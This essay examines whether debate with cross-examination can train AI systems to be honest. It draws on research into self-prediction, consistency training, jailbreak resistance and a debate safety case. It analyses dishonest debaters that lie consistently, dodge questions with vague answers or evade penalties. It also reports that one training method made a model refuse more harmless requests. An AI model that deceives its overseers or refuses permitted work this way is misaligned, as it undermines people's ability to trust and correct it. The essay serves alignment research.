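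Other mixtures fail too. Suppose the members of a team play different moves with probability $m$. The other team can respond by always playing rock, always paper or always scissors. When the first team's members match, one of these responses wins, one loses and one draws, so the average score of the three responses is exactly $m$. At least one of them therefore scores $m$ or more, which makes it a winning response if $m$ is above zero. If $m$ is zero, the first team must always play the same move, which the other team can beat.

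The team that is hardest to exploit plays rock 41% of the time and paper 59%, with each member choosing independently. A team that always plays paper still beats it by 0.66 points per game on average. Whatever strategies the two teams use, at least one could gain about that much by switching, so the game doesn't even have an approximate equilibrium between teams.

A shared secret would solve this. If both members of a team saw the same hidden random number, they could use it to pick the same unpredictable move. In a debate, private notes could serve as the secret. But Barnes and colleagues also assume that each debater knows everything the other knows. This lets an honest debater foresee its opponent's answers, but it also rules out secrets, which are the obvious way to give the game an equilibrium.

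The course of training in such a game is hard to predict. Suppose both teams always play rock, and one gradually shifts towards paper. Its members often fail to match at first, so it does worse than a draw until each plays paper more than two thirds of the time. Training in small steps could therefore get stuck on rock, while training in larger steps could cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock.

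The comparison with debate is imperfect because the teams move at the same time, whereas in cross-examination the honest debater hears the copies' answers before choosing an objection. This makes unpredictability less useful, but it still helps a dishonest debater on points that the examiner doesn't have enough questions to cover.

### Can a model predict its copy?

An honest debater would need fewer questions if it could already predict its opponent's answers, but a copy of the model that has focused on its own case may not be able to predict them.

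In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested how well models predict their own answers. They asked a model, for example, what the second character of its reply to a given prompt would be, or whether the reply would be an even number. The model had to predict this without writing out any reasoning. They then gave it the prompt in a separate context and compared its reply with the prediction.

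Before training, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as always guessing the most common answer would. After training on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, GPT-4o improved from 32.6% to 49.4% accuracy on types of prompt it hadn't trained on. Llama 3.1 70B reached 48.5%. When GPT-4o trained on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour, it predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time.

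The models' predictions also partly kept up with changes in their behaviour. Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which changed how it answered other prompts. Its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. Training keeps changing debaters, so predictions that matched only their earlier behaviour would soon be out of date.

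However, the models failed on tasks that resemble cross-examination more closely. They couldn't predict features of long replies, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. Llama correctly predicted whether it would give in to hints or follow-ups such as "Are you sure?" 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o correctly predicted Llama's behavior 76.5% of the time. Self-prediction training also didn't clearly improve the models' ability to coordinate with copies of themselves. A debater faces all of these difficulties when it has to guess how its opponent will explain an argument under pressure.

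Other researchers dispute that these results show introspection, meaning special access to one's own internal states. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that a model may predict itself better than another model does simply because the two differ, for example in training data. Some of the newer work cited in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) concerns whether models notice noise that researchers add to their internal activity, which is a different ability.

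The dispute matters less for debate than for claims about self-knowledge. An examiner needs correct predictions, whether they come from introspection or from similarity between the copies. But even the trained models were wrong about half the time on short, simple answers. The opponent also has a different prompt, with instructions to defend the other side.

### Asking instead of predicting

Binder and colleagues note that you can find out what a model would do in a situation by running it in that situation. An honest debater can do the same by questioning copies of its opponent, but this takes a lot of computing power.

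If an argument contains 20 ambiguous terms and the examiner collects ten answers about each, the debate requires 200 extra model calls. A training run of 100,000 such debates requires 20 million. A reasoning model may also write thousands of words before each short answer.

The formal argument about a computation of a billion steps requires many more calls. If each state has 1,000 bits, the honest debater may have to ask about all 1,000 at each of the 30 halvings. With ten answers per bit, one debate would take 300,000 calls, far more than the "moderate number" of questions in the 2019 rules. The original argument avoids this only by assuming that the honest debater already knows what the copies would say.

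For ordinary arguments, 200 calls may be acceptable, especially if a debater first predicts which terms are worth asking about. A poor prediction would then waste some questions but wouldn't decide the debate.

### Rewarding the most common answer

The most direct way to make copies agree is to sample many answers and train the model towards the most common one. Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024) did this for mathematics and logic problems in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, without giving the model any correct answers.

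1. The model writes several solutions to a problem, usually eight, at a temperature of 0.7.
2. Software extracts the final answers and counts how many solutions gave each.
3. A solution with the most common answer becomes the winner, and one with the least common answer becomes the loser. The researchers drop the problem if too few solutions share the winning answer. In the first round on mathematics, at least half had to.
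4. Training makes the winner more likely relative to the loser.

Each pair has a weight,

$$w = \frac{V^+ - V^-}{k}$$

where $V^+$ and $V^-$ are the numbers of votes for the winning and losing answers and $k$ is the number of solutions. A split of six to two among eight solutions gives a weight of 0.5. A four-to-four split gives 0, so the model learns nothing from it.

The table shows the percentage of problems that Llama 3 8B solved at temperature zero, before training and after two rounds of it. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and MATH contains harder ones from competitions.

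| Training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2% | 14.5% |
| Most common answers | 63.9% | 19.7% |
| Correct answers | 64.3% | 20.3% |
| Correct answers where available, most common answers elsewhere | 66.6% | 20.5% |

Training on the most common answers worked almost as well as training on the correct ones. The share of solutions that agreed with the most common answer also rose with each round. Prasad and colleagues suggest that the model was becoming more accurate, that this kind of training generally reduces variety, and that single answers were becoming more like the result of a vote.

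The method works because common answers to these problems are usually right. The correlation between an answer's share of the votes and its accuracy was about 0.8. On MATH, only about a quarter of the original training problems produced a clear majority, so the researchers had the model write more. They also note that the method needs a final answer that software can extract. A cross-examination question like "What did you mean by 'the iceberg'?" doesn't have one.

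### Training across different prompts

Cross-examination also changes the prompt, so copies need to agree under different wordings and contexts. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 answer questions without misleading cues. They then added a cue to each question, such as a user's suggestion that a randomly chosen option was correct, and trained the model to give its original reasoning and answer. This method, BCT, doesn't require known correct answers either.

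They trained the model on only one kind of cue, the user's suggestion, and then tested it on nine kinds. For most cues, the table shows how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the prompt steered it toward that answer. For "Are you sure?", it shows how often the model abandoned a correct answer. For option order, it shows how often swapping the options changed the model's choice. They trained the control model on its own answers to questions without cues.

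| Cue | Before training | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| Order of two options | 51% | 48% | 49% |
| Average of the eight cues not used in training | 43% | 38% | 27% |

Because BCT improved results on "Are you sure?", it may help honest copies keep their answers under pressure from an examiner. But it barely helped when the cue was an argument for a wrong answer, which is the cue most like a debate. Chua and colleagues suggest that the model was copying flawed steps from the argument, whereas most other cues only drew its attention to one option.

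Variety in the training prompts also mattered. With 64 paraphrases of the user's suggestion, the average reduction on the other cues was 37%, but it fell to 20% when the researchers used only one. A debater trained to resist one loaded question might therefore still give in to another.

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) applied BCT to Google's Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They also introduced activation consistency training (ACT), which trains the model's internal activations on the prompt with the cue to match those on the clean prompt. ACT matches activations only over the final part of the text, which is the same in both prompts.

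Both methods helped Gemma 3 27B resist a user's wrong suggestion. It did so 67.8% of the time before training, 79.5% after BCT and 80.1% after ACT. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved less, from 86.0% to 89.2% with BCT and to 86.7% with ACT, but it had less room to improve.

The methods differed more on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a model into answering harmful requests. On one test, BCT reduced the share of successful attacks on Gemini from 67.8% to 2.9%, while ACT reduced it only to 52.2%. However, after BCT, Gemini also answered fewer harmless requests that looked harmful, and its answer rate on one set of them fell from 98.1% to 73.1%. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding examples of harmless requests to the training data would fix this.

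*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) trains a model to give explanations that are consistent with its answers. The model writes five explanations of an answer, and software estimates which parts of the input influenced each one. Training then favours the explanation whose influences best match those behind the answer over the one whose influences match worst. This is closer to asking a debater what it meant, since the explanation has to fit an answer the model has already given.

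All of these experiments used ordinary questions or requests, and none trained debaters that defend assigned answers before a judge. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* comes closer, but its models discuss a problem to agree on an answer.

An experimenter could adapt BCT by asking a frozen copy of the debater a neutral question about what it meant, then training the live debater to give the same answer after hearing the rest of the debate. The training should cover only questions about meaning, so that a debater keeps to what it meant by "the iceberg" in round two but can still admit in round five that its claim was false. Irpan and colleagues warn that models trained to ignore irrelevant information may learn to ignore too much, which for a debater could include valid objections.

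### What agreement alone rewards

*Position* (2026) argues that it is time to optimise language models for self-consistency. In a debate, however, a model can become more consistent without becoming more honest.

A model trained to answer consistently may settle on a falsehood. Suppose its answer to a yes-or-no question is right 40% of the time, so two copies agree 52% of the time. Agreement falls to 50% if training raises the share of right answers to 50%, but rises to 58% if training lowers that share to 30%. A reward for agreement therefore pushes the model towards whichever answer is already more common. Irpan and colleagues likewise warn that their methods could make a model consistently unsafe, and they trained only on prompts where the model had originally behaved safely.

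A reward for avoiding contradictions can favour a liar over an honest debater. Barnes and colleagues worried that judges might reward only complete honesty, so training would give a dishonest debater no reason to become slightly more honest. One reader replied that if debates end when someone gets caught, the debater who lies more will usually get caught first, but this is true only if lying is what gets debaters caught. Suppose each round tests both debaters for contradictions, and an honest debater fails 5% of the tests by accident while a well-prepared liar fails 1%. The honest debater then loses 84% of the debates that end with only one of them caught.

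A debater can also avoid contradictions by being vague. Copies of a debater that always reply "it depends on the context" agree perfectly. In the jailbreak experiments, Gemini more often played along with the role a user gave it after ACT, while dodging the request without openly refusing. A judge would find similar dodges in a debate harder to notice than a refusal.

Penalising evasion discourages it only if the penalty is large enough. If a debater loses one point for a contradiction and a dishonest debater's copies contradict it 60% of the time, it loses 0.6 points on average by answering, so the penalty for dodging must be at least that large. An honest debater would also incur this penalty when it rejects a badly framed question. If a fifth of its opponent's questions are badly framed, a 0.6-point penalty takes away 0.12 points per question on average, about three times what the honest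 debater loses through slips at a 5% error rate. The judge could waive the penalty for fair objections, but would have to identify which objections are fair.

Rewarding agreement can hide uncertainty. If the evidence gives a claim a 70% chance of being true, a model that says "true" every time is more consistent than one whose answers vary, but it sounds too certain. The judge also loses the variation that can reveal a guess. In experiments by Prasad and colleagues, the benefit of voting among eight answers shrank between the first and second rounds of training, from 10.5 to 7.2 percentage points on GSM8K and from 8.3 to 4.9 on MATH.

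A debater that states a probability, such as "70%", every time is both consistent and honest about its doubt. There is some evidence that models can learn to report such numbers about their own behaviour. Binder and colleagues compared how often models gave certain answers with how often they predicted giving them. On one task, training reduced Llama's average error from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points, although the training examples contained only its most likely answers. But the property being predicted was the second character of an animal's name, which is much simpler than the meaning of an argument.

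Rewarding accuracy as well as agreement also helps, as the last row of the table for Prasad and colleagues shows. When they knew the correct answer, they required the winning solution to be correct and the losing one to be wrong. They had to discard problems where no such pair existed, including any where all the sampled solutions were wrong, so this version doesn't correct mistakes that every copy repeats. Accuracy is harder to reward in debates because many of the questions debate is meant for have no known answers. Developers could include some questions with known answers in training and hope that the resulting honesty carries over to the others.

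### What the safety case assumes

UK AISI's safety case sketch from 2025 sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on a system trained through debate. It makes four main claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. In such an equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The system stays about as honest during deployment.
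4. The deployment can tolerate the remaining errors.

The sketch relies on prover-estimator debate, which assumes that arguments are stable, and on human judgements that reward correct answers reliably enough. It doesn't need copies of a debater to agree under repeated questioning, which is the main requirement of cross-examination. A developer who added cross-examination to the game would have to defend relying on the debate method and the human judgements again.

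The first claim would fail if the new game had no equilibrium, as Barnes and colleagues suspect. Even if an equilibrium existed, a training run that has stopped changing might not have reached it. In the rock-paper-scissors example, two teams that always play rock can't improve in small steps, but either could win every game by switching entirely to paper. The word "global" excludes such cases because it means that no other strategy, however different, does much better. To support the claim, a developer would have to search for very different strategies, such as new ways to evade questions.

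The second claim would depend on how often honest debaters make mistakes. If one contradiction loses the debate, an honest debater can lose because of an occasional slip. A dishonest debater with a well-rehearsed story might do better, and training could then reach an equilibrium in which lying is the best strategy. A developer would therefore need to make honest copies more reliable, or make the rules more tolerant of slips, before treating success in the game as evidence of honesty.
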